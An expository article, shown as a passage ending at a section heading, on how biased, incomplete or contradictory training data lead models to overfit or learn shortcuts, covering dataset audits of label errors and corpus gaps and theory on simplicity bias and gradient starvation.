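# Overfitting to biased, incomplete or contradictory training data

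## What overfitting is, and three ways training data can mislead

Overfitting occurs when a model matches its training data closely but predicts poorly on other data. The idea predates machine learning and applies wherever someone fits a curve with adjustable parameters to a limited set of measurements. In machine learning, the term covers two problems. A model can fit chance features of one sample, or it can fit a pattern that holds throughout its data source but fails where people use the model. Biased, incomplete or contradictory training data can make a wrong rule the best fit, and a developer who tests the model on more data of the same kind may not notice the error.

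### How a model learns, and how developers test it

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a prediction f(x). In the standard setting each training example pairs an input with a recorded answer y, the label. Language models fit the same description, with a stretch of text as the input and the next word as the answer. A loss function ℓ puts a price on each mistake. The simplest charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one; squared loss charges the square of the distance between prediction and answer. Training adjusts the parameters, usually in many small steps, to bring down the average loss over the n examples:

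training error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

In statistics, empirical risk minimisation means training a model to minimise its average loss on the training examples. The goal, however, is a low expected loss on new examples, and *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) treats this mismatch as central to the subject. The training loss also doesn't measure why an answer is right, so the algorithm can use any feature of the input that lowers the average.

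A low training error therefore doesn't show that a model will do well on new data. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares two students who prepare for an exam with past papers. One memorises every old answer. The other has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and gets about 90% whether the exam questions are old or new. The memoriser gets 100% if the examiners reuse old questions, but may be unable to answer new ones.

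To test a model on examples it hasn't seen, developers split the data at random, train on one part and score the finished model on the rest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three conditions for this score to estimate the model's expected error: the held-out examples must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

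Developers can easily break the independence requirement without cheating. A developer who tries many models and keeps the one with the best test score has, in effect, used the test data for training. The blog post *train test split* (2025) simulates this with 400 training examples, 100 test examples and 24 settings of one type of model. Over 600 repetitions, the selected model's test score exceeded its true accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points. That error is small for such a small test set, and testing on a fresh sample from the same source would reveal it.

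### Fitting the accidents of a sample

In the narrow sense, overfitting means fitting a model to chance features of its training sample, so that its error is higher on new examples from the same source. According to IEEE's *Overfitting*, such a model fits sampling noise, measurement error and structure that happens to occur in that sample as if they were signal. For example, a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through every point, including the measurement errors, and be far from the true curve between them.

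The classical explanation imagines that someone repeats the training many times, each time on a new sample of the same size from the same source. The models that result will differ. *Bias* is the distance between their average prediction and the truth, and *variance* is the amount by which their predictions scatter around that average. For squared loss the expected error on a new example splits exactly:

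expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is the part of the answer that no model could predict from the input. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has high bias, because it can't follow the curve whatever sample it is fitted to. A polynomial that passes through every data point has high variance, because its shape changes greatly from one sample to the next. As models grow more flexible, bias falls and variance rises, so on the classical account the error on fresh data falls and then rises in a U shape. Developers were meant to choose the level of flexibility at the bottom of the U, and textbooks warned that a model with no training error was well past that point.

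Many neural networks are exceptions to that warning. They are overparameterised, meaning large enough to fit every training example, including wrong labels, yet they still predict well. Belkin and colleagues showed that test error often peaks at about the size where a model can only just fit all its training data, then falls again as the model grows, typically to below the lowest point of the earlier U-shaped curve. They named this pattern double descent. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), double descent does not mean that larger models always do better, and the decomposition into bias and variance still holds because variance rises sharply near the peak and shrinks beyond it.

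Double descent also occurs outside neural networks, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces it with simple linear models. It means that a perfect fit to the training data doesn't imply a bad model. Narrow overfitting is still common, though, and it has become a practical concern for language models, because developers are running short of new text and so train on the same text repeatedly. After enough passes, the loss on held-out text starts to rise again, a problem that *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sets out to reduce. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that larger models reach that point sooner, and that strong weight decay, which penalises large parameter values, cut the overfitting by about 70%.

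### Fitting a pattern that holds only at the source

Everything so far assumes that the model will meet the kind of data it trained on. Often it will not. Call the population that the training examples come from the source distribution, and the population on which people use the model the target distribution. In the broad sense, overfitting means fitting patterns that hold in the source but fail in the target, even if tests on the source look good. The error that users experience then has three parts:

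error in use = training error + generalisation gap + source–target gap

The generalisation gap is the error on fresh source data minus the training error. The source–target gap is the error on target data minus the error on fresh source data. Adding both gaps to the training error therefore gives the error on target data. Held-out examples come from the source, so their error estimates the training error plus the generalisation gap, but not the source–target gap. A larger held-out set only makes this estimate more precise. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out portion through the whole dataset, has the same limitation. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, only a comparison between different datasets will reveal a shift. Dive into Deep Learning goes further, stating that once the training and test distributions may differ, nothing follows about performance without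 some further assumption about how they are related.

A model can score much lower on new data than on its original test set, even when people work hard to make the two alike. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They took images from the same website and a similar period, and gave the same labelling instructions to workers on the same platform. Every model they tried did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 test images, chance explains about one point of the drop. Years of tuning on the old test set does not seem to be the cause, because the models kept almost the same ranking and those with higher original scores tended to lose less. The team concluded that the two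 sets of images differed slightly in difficulty, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images. This is good evidence that a held-out score can mislead by ten points or more after an unintended change in the data. It is weaker evidence that the models had learned wrong rules, because harder images would also lower the score of a sound rule.

Many authors use "overfitting" only for the generalisation gap and speak of distribution shift where source and target differ. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), which ran the same kind of test on a smaller image collection, finds no sign of overfitting to the test set and attributes the lost accuracy to a small distribution shift. The Carnegie Mellon University notes likewise list overfitting and distribution shift as separate reasons why data-mining projects fail. By contrast, *Measuring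 the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022), a work on credit scoring, treats a shift in the input data as one cause of overfitting. According to *train test split*, Benjamin Recht, the first author of the ImageNet study, distinguishes "contextual overfitting", where the new data differ from the training data, from two kinds that arise on data of the same sort.

Even without any shift, people use the term "overfitting" loosely. The review *Deep learning* (2021) says they use it for both a suspiciously close fit to the training data and the poor predictions they expect to follow, although deep learning models often fit that closely without predicting poorly. The abstract of *What is overfitting?* (2021), by a philosopher, distinguishes a large gap between training and test error from the case where a simpler model would have predicted better.

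The narrow usage is worth keeping because the two gaps need different remedies. More data from the same source, or a penalty on complexity, will usually shrink a generalisation gap but may do nothing for a source–target gap. The broad usage is useful when the training data supported two rules and the model learned the one that fitted the source better, but the other would have worked on the target data too, because the failure then results from the fit. If the right answers have changed since the developers collected the data, no rule learned from those data could have been expected to hold, and "distribution shift" is the better description.

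### Biased, incomplete and contradictory data

Three kinds of flaw in the training data can put a model in that situation.

Data are *biased* when some feature goes with the answer more or less often than it does in the target distribution. Suppose an office trains a junk-mail filter on its own mail, where nearly every message with an exclamation mark in the subject line is an advertisement. If a family that puts exclamation marks in everything then uses the filter, it will throw away birthday invitations. The office's records contain no errors, but the link between exclamation marks and advertisements doesn't hold for the family's mail.

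Data are *incomplete* when they leave out cases, directions or limits that a learner needs to tell the right rule from a wrong one. A newcomer who has parked in a town only on weekdays, and paid each time, cannot know whether parking is free on Sundays. "Always pay" and "pay except on Sundays" fit the newcomer's experience equally well, and another hundred weekdays would not show which rule is right.

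Data are *contradictory* when the same question appears with different answers. In one household, one person puts greasy pizza boxes in the paper recycling and another puts them in the general rubbish. A child who watches both can't find a consistent rule without also noticing who is holding the box. Contradictory data also include examples whose recorded answer is wrong, which machine-learning researchers call label noise.

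Bias in training data means that the sample is skewed. In the bias-variance trade-off, "bias" means the systematic error of a model too rigid for its task, which can occur even when the sample is representative. A model flexible enough to have almost no bias in this second sense can still learn a misleading rule from a skewed sample.

### A worked example: the portable scanner

Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 chest scans to train a model that detects a lung disease. Half come from ill patients. Staff wheel a portable scanner to people too sick to leave their beds, so 450 of the 500 ill patients had a portable scan, compared with 50 of the 500 healthy ones. These numbers are invented, but hospitals have reported real cases like this.

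The model could learn either of two rules. The first, that a portable scan means the patient is ill, is correct for the 450 ill patients with portable scans and the 450 healthy patients without them, or 900 out of 1,000. The second, based on how the lungs look, is correct 85% of the time, on either machine and for ill and healthy patients alike. At a second hospital, half the patients are again ill but every scan is portable, so the first rule classifies everyone as ill and is correct for half of them.

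| Rule | Training scans | Held-out scans, first hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Portable means ill" | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Reads the lungs | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Empirical risk minimisation selects the scanner rule because its training error is 10%, against 15% for the alternative, and the held-out test leads to the same choice. The scanner rule has no generalisation gap, so it does not overfit in the narrow sense. Its 50% error in the second hospital consists of 10 points of training error and 40 points of source–target gap. Training on a million scans from the first hospital would not change which rule is selected.

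With these numbers, a model that used both the scanner type and the look of the lungs would be no more accurate than one that used the scanner type alone. Among the portable scans on which the lungs look healthy, about 68 come from ill patients and about 42 from healthy ones, so "ill" is still the better guess. The same calculation makes "healthy" the better guess for every scan from the fixed machine. If the model could judge how clearly the lungs look ill or healthy, it would go against the scanner type in the clearest cases, but the best-fitting model would still rely on the scanner type. Real networks may have a further reason to rely on it, because they tend to learn simple rules first.

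Researchers call a rule like "portable means ill" a *shortcut*, or a spurious correlation. It relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in training but does not determine it. The state of the lungs is the *core feature*, which determines the right answer in every setting. The 900 scans on which the shortcut works form the *majority group*, and the 100 on which it fails form the *minority group*. On the minority group, the shortcut scores zero, while the lung rule still scores 85%. A developer who had recorded the scanner type and scored the minority group separately could have caught the problem using only the first hospital's data. The developer would track the *worst-group error*, the error rate on whichever group the model handles worst. But if the first hospital had used the portable scanner for all of its ill patients and none of its healthy ones, the minority group would be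 empty. The data would then be incomplete as well as biased, and the shortcut would score the same as a perfect reading of the lungs, however the developer scored the data.

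## What audits find wrong in training sets

The hospital in the scanner example could have found its problem before training a model, by counting how many ill and healthy patients had a portable scan. Dataset audits do this kind of counting to find how often a feature appears with an answer, how many labels are wrong, or which groups are scarce. They can't establish that a model will learn anything wrong from the data, because that also depends on the model and how developers train it.

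### Clues that give away the answer

Natural language inference is a standard test of language understanding. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Researchers built two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, by paying online workers to write one hypothesis of each kind for each premise. The hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal the label, because a sentence such as "the man is asleep" can be entailed by one premise and contradicted by another.

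In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested whether a simple classifier could label pairs of sentences, each a premise and a hypothesis, from the hypothesis alone. The classifier used only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for guessing. The hypotheses must therefore contain clues to the label that don't depend on their relation to the premises. Researchers call such clues annotation artefacts.

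To find them, the team measured how strongly each word goes with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Pointwise mutual information is above zero when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. "Nobody", "no" and "never" were associated with contradiction, as were "sleeping", which contradicts most activities, and "cat", probably because many of the photographs behind SNLI showed dogs. General words such as "animal" and "some" were associated with entailment, and "because", "tall" and "sad" with the neutral label. Length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. The workers' instructions may have caused some of this, because their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

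No single item is wrong, but the data as a whole are biased, and deleting the items that contain telltale words doesn't easily fix that. If someone removed every item labeled "contradiction" that contains "no", the word would appear only in the other two classes and become a new clue.

Gururangan and colleagues also trained three strong models on the full items. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests that the model relied on the clues, though the remaining items may also be harder for other reasons. Its score of 72.7% on items where the clues mislead means that it had also learned a good deal besides them.

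A model can also use a writer's personal habits as clues to the answer. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, in which a few workers wrote most of the examples. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to recognise the five most productive writers in each dataset. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on the CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 on the MultiNLI writers. Adding the writer's identity to each example raised the model's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%. The gain on CommonsenseQA was smaller and could have been due to chance.

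Geva and colleagues then tested the model on writers absent from its training data. For five groups of minor contributors to OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size. Results for the other two datasets were mixed. To check whether the unseen writers' questions were simply harder, the team moved 10% to 30% of a major contributor's questions into the training set. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points in both question-answering datasets and barely changed in MultiNLI. A random split would have hidden the problem because it puts the same writers in both the training and test sets.

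A pattern that strongly predicts a label may still have no effect on a model. Ravuru and Srivastava (*UNMASK*, 2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in MultiNLI and kept ten that reliably occurred with a particular label. They then edited items to remove each pattern without changing the right answer, and measured whether the trained model became less inclined to give the associated label. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of its label by ten. The researchers could test 13 patterns in two sets of film reviews, and none affected the model. An edit can change other features of a sentence, so the test may overstate how much a model relies on a pattern.

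Data on which AI assistant answers people prefer contains similar clues. Ravuru and Srivastava found that in one part of RewardBench2, a benchmark of such preferences, only one of the ten strongest patterns was a particular word, and that length and formatting often marked the rejected answer. They did not test whether any model used these patterns.

### Wrong and disputed labels

Checking every label in a large dataset by hand is too expensive, so auditors use a model to choose which ones people should check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten widely used datasets with a method called confident learning. It has five steps:

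1. A model gives each example a probability for every possible label. It must not have trained on the examples it scores.
2. For each label j, the auditors average the probability of j over all the examples that carry that label. This average is the threshold for j.
3. They count the examples labelled i whose probability for j reaches the threshold for j. An example that reaches several thresholds counts only under its most probable label.
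4. They rescale the counts to match the number of examples carrying each label, then divide by the size of the dataset. This estimates how often each recorded label i goes with each true label j. Adding up the cases where i and j differ gives the estimated error rate.
5. For each example, they subtract the highest probability of any other label from the probability of the recorded one. They flag the examples with the lowest results, taking as many as the estimated error rate implies.

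Suppose a model gives "cheetah" an average probability of 0.6 across pictures labelled "cheetah". That average is the threshold for "cheetah", so a picture labelled "tiger" counts as a probable cheetah if the model gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.7. Separate thresholds for each label are useful because models give lower probabilities to some labels than to others. The method assumes that the chance of a mix-up depends only on the true class, not on the particular picture.

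Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example. They saw the recorded label and the model's suggestion, without being told which was which, and chose one, both or neither. The team counted an error when fewer than three workers supported the recorded label. For the two largest datasets, workers reviewed only a sample of the flagged examples, and the team extrapolated from the results. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, so the flags alone would have been an unreliable measure of label errors.

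| Dataset | Contents | Label errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small images, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small images, 100 classes | 5.85% |
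| QuickDraw | Doodles | 10.12% |

The average error rate of 3.3% is a minimum, because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed ImageNet pictures that the method had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, and the team estimated ImageNet's true error rate at closer to 20%. In more than half of these additional cases, the picture showed both the labelled object and another candidate. Only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures clearly deserved the other label instead.

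Most of these figures describe test sets. Training labels often come from the same process, so they probably have similar error rates, but the study did not measure them. It did find signs that models learn the errors. On the ImageNet pictures where workers agreed on a replacement label, the large model NASNet ranked first of 34 by the original, wrong labels and 29th by the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues could not tell whether the large models had fitted errors in the training labels or whether years of tuning on the test set had favoured models that reproduce its errors. They also used a model related to ResNet-18 to help select the pictures and suggest new labels, which may have favoured similar models.

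Language-model benchmarks have similar error rates. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) cites a rate of at least 5% for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it cites an earlier estimate of 36% and argues that the true rate is much higher. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because some auditors count ambiguous questions as errors and others only wrong answers.

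In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) identified suspect benchmark questions with a statistical method from educational testing, which compares many test-takers' results on each question. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no objective answer, compared with 3% of the others. Land traced many errors to older datasets, whose labels benchmark builders had copied without checking. The same errors can enter the training data of reward models, which score an assistant's answers during training.

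Experts also miss errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled several benchmarks and still found slight inconsistencies in a part of MMLU that another team's experts had already corrected. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) then found more invalid questions in two of the relabelled benchmarks. Some GSM8K answer keys, for example, treat percentage growth as if it added the same amount each year.

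### What web corpora lack

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn from a huge corpus of unlabelled text, so auditors look mainly at what is scarce. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit, covers the 30.9 billion documents of FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web pages. It assigns documents to countries by web address and finds that the amount of text per region differs by a factor of more than 100. At the extremes, the collections hold 1.33 billion documents of British English and 546 of Chichewa from Malawi.

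All 266 combinations of region and cultural topic in the audit had at least 50 documents. An earlier version of the analysis had shown almost no documents for several regions, including the whole Caribbean, because it used only about a fiftieth of the English text. The complete data still support only rough conclusions. Just 25.6% of the documents had an address that pointed to a country, and the automatic topic labels agreed with human judgement in 22.4% of the cases checked.

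Differences between languages are larger still. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, an older multilingual corpus, has 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and 600,000 of Javanese. Even among FineWeb-2's non-English languages, Russian accounts for 13.26% of documents and Standard Arabic for 1.26%, according to *Apertus* (2025).

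Document counts can overstate how well a dataset covers a small language. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that 1,320 of its 1,868 combinations of language and script get more than half of their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. A model could learn the grammar of such a language from data that contains little everyday conversation. The manual audit *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026) found that web-scraped data for Lombard, a minority language of northern Italy and Switzerland, was almost entirely noise, boilerplate or other languages. Cleaner, hand-made collections contained almost no text in the eastern varieties of Lombard.

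English training data has gaps too. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, an English corpus of 156 billion tokens from a 2019 web crawl. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of its pages. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03% as many, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location only roughly indicates where a writer lives, but that imprecision is unlikely to explain differences this large. Google's patent site contributed more text than any other website, and some of that text was machine-translated.

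### What filters remove

Developers create some gaps when they clean a corpus. C4's developers deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of the deleted pages by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, law or politics. The filter removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labeled African American English and 32% of those it labeled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labeled White-aligned English.

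The classifier's mistakes make these dialect figures uncertain. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the same classifier on 12 corpora and found African American English in 0.0009% to 0.18% of documents. But when native speakers read a sample from C4, they found features of the dialect in only 44.7% of the texts that the classifier had narrowly labelled as African American English, and in 23% of those with its most confident labels. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The dialect may therefore be even rarer than the counts suggest, unless the classifier also misses many genuine examples.

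Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, and 13 were more likely to remove text classed as African American English than text classed as White mainstream English. The researchers chose this text with the same classifier, so some of the removals may have been justified. In a separate test on known African American English, 11 of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of real conversations over song lyrics and social media posts. Such transcripts are rare online, which suggests the choice of sources matters more than the filter.

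Filters also flag text about some groups more often than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The word list used for C4 flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs did the opposite, flagging 3.5% of the sentences about transgender people and 5.7% of those about cisgender people, so the effect depends on the filter. These rates apply only to flagged text, not to the web as a whole. Two students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, but the team had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

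It is harder to show that a model inherited a skew from its corpus. Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in C4 paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". A question-answering model pretrained partly on C4 showed the same preference when choosing between people of two ethnic groups. The team noted that this match does not prove C4 caused the preference. The model had also trained on other data, and only retraining on an altered corpus could show whether C4 did.

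## Why theory expects biased data to teach the wrong rule

An audit can find a clue that correlates with an answer, but it can't show whether a model will use that clue. Theorists have proved a limit on how much worse a model can do on data from a new distribution. No single theorem predicts which rule a model will learn when several fit its training data, but results from simplified networks suggest that easy rules have a large advantage.

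### A limit on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit for tasks with two possible answers. For every rule h that a model could learn,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × divergence + joint error

The source error is h's error rate on fresh source data. The joint error is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single available rule achieves. Half the divergence is the largest difference between source and target in how often two available rules disagree. The divergence depends only on the inputs, so developers can estimate it without labels, though using an estimate adds an extra term that shrinks as the samples grow.

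To prove the limit, let h* be the rule with the smallest joint error. On target data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on target data is at most their rate on source data plus half the divergence. On source data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and half the divergence gives the limit.

Suppose the model in the scanner example can choose only between "portable means ill" and the lung rule. The lung rule is wrong on 15% of scans at each hospital, and adding the two gives a joint error of 30%. The two rules disagree on 22% of scans at the first hospital and 50% at the second. The difference, 28%, is half the divergence.

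| Rule | Source error | Half the divergence | Joint error | Limit | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Portable means ill" | 10% | 28% | 30% | 68% | 50% |
| Reads the lungs | 15% | 28% | 30% | 73% | 15% |

Both bounds hold, but the worse rule has the lower bound. The last two terms are the same for every rule, so only source error affects how the bound ranks them, and training produced the scanner rule because its source error was lower. A large divergence means that some available rule may fail at the second hospital, but it doesn't identify that rule or show whether training will find it.

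A small divergence is not reassuring either, because the joint error is still large if the inputs look alike in the training and target data but the right answers differ. Calculating the joint error requires target labels. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) gives examples of this failure and proposes a divergence that compares inputs and answers together. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) replaces the joint error with the error of one distribution's labelling rule on the other, but that also depends on the target answers. Even the divergence is hard to estimate in practice. According to *ODD* (2025), which is about predicting performance after a shift, such bounds therefore seldom give a direct estimate of target performance.

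### Easy features first

When several rules fit the source data perfectly, the training procedure determines which one the network learns. Several rules would fit perfectly at the first hospital if scanner type and illness always went together and the lungs in the scan always showed whether the patient was ill. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. Each step uses a small batch of examples to compute the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

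In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested which features this procedure picks up. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is high for one class and low for the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the feature.

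The team built data with one simple feature and 49 complex five-band features, each enough to give the right answer every time. They then shuffled a feature's values among the test examples and checked whether the trained network's predictions changed. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all the others made no difference, even with 249 complex features. Lack of data or capacity can't explain why the networks ignored the complex features, because they learned them perfectly once the researchers removed the simple one.

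The same happened with pictures. Each image in one class had a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and each image in the other had the digit one above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified the images entirely by the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Networks can also favour a simple feature over a complex one that fits the data better. In another test, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while every seven-band feature was always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. They scored 98% to 99.9% on the training data, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions. Here simplicity bias raised the error even on new data from the same distribution as the training data.

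Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. The data had one linear feature, one three-band feature and many columns of noise. After training, the weights on the linear feature were larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

Researchers built these artificial datasets to have obvious features because they had no general definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. The bias may be less absolute than the first experiments suggested. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digits and vehicles with a method that treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and found networks that do use the vehicle photographs. The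 network's design also matters. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which special activation functions produce a bias towards complex rules instead.

It is also uncertain whether simplicity is the cause. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, reviews evidence that networks learn the average difference between classes before subtler statistics, and that language models' earliest predictions reflect how common each word is. It suggests that networks might actually favour patterns that occur unusually often, and that these happen to be the simple ones in most data. The two explanations have similar consequences for a developer with biased data, because a shortcut is often both simple and frequent.

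### How one feature starves another

Learning the shortcut first would do little harm if the network went on to learn the core feature. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, explain why it may not. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

Each training example changes the parameters in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), where the margin m is positive when the model gives the right answer and grows with its confidence in that answer. This factor is 0.5 when the model is undecided (m = 0) and 0.0067 when m = 5, about 75 times smaller. If the network already gives the right answer confidently from the scanner type, an image of an ill patient's lungs hardly changes the parameters, even if it contains plenty of information about the disease.

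The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described frequent features starving rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues define it more generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that when two features differ in strength and the network's learning of them is linked, the stronger starves the weaker. The proof assumes two classes, a weak link between the features, and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its parameters.

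A small experiment shows the effect without the last assumption. Researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, another optimiser and the usual penalties on complexity didn't restore the curved boundary.

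Their better-known test, on coloured digits, is weaker evidence for starvation. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the recorded label 80% or 90% of the time in training, depending on the batch of data, but only 10% of the time in the test. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, while one trained on grey images scored 73.0%. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could match the recorded label at most 75% of the time. Colour was the better predictor in training, so a network would have favoured it just by fitting the data, even without starvation.

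Starvation can also be useful when the strongest feature still works on the target data, because a network that never learns the weaker features can't overfit to them. But if the strongest feature fails, the network has nothing else to use. Pezeshki and colleagues give the example of a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network can fit every page by learning to find the arrows, and further training then won't teach it chess.

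How strong must a shortcut be to come first? Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition, again for networks that behave almost linearly:

shortcut strength × (2α − 1) > core strength

Here α is the majority group's share of the training data. At 90%, as in the scanner example, the network learns the shortcut faster if it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. At 50%, the network never learns the shortcut faster, because the shortcut no longer predicts anything. The theorem covers only the start of training. The same paper also describes training a standard image network on Waterbirds, a collection of land and water birds shown against land or water backgrounds. The network's response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird. A shortcut that is learned first may later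 give way to the core feature. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a network used a digit's colour at first and its shape later, although random noise in the data could keep colour dominant.

### A shortcut against an XOR rule

Treating a network as almost linear leaves out much of how real networks learn features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) avoids that simplification. Its inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The right answer depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the answer. The third number is the shortcut and matches the answer in all but a small minority of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

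The network has two layers, and every training step uses a fresh batch of examples. Its learning goes through two main phases:

1. The weights on the shortcut and on the XOR rule both start to grow by a constant factor per step. The shortcut also gets a direct push from every batch, and the corresponding push towards XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d. The shortcut soon dominates every prediction.
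2. The majority examples now have large margins, so the shortcut grows more slowly. The same large margins remove most of the gradient that would have taught the network XOR.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. At that point, the network has seen enough data that it could have learned XOR had the shortcut been absent. The theorem requires small starting weights, large batches and, most restrictively, a minority share that shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log(d).

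The outcome may differ if the minority share stays fixed. Minority examples counteract the shortcut, and in a simplified analysis of a single neuron, the shortcut's margin stops growing at log((1 − q)/q), where q is the minority share. The majority examples therefore still contribute some gradient, and the neuron slowly learns XOR from it. By the formula in that analysis, cutting q from 10% to 1% makes this learning about four times slower. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, the full network eventually classified both groups perfectly, although the shortcut remained in a separate set of neurons. There is still no full proof for a fixed minority share.

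### Counting the cost of a rule in bits

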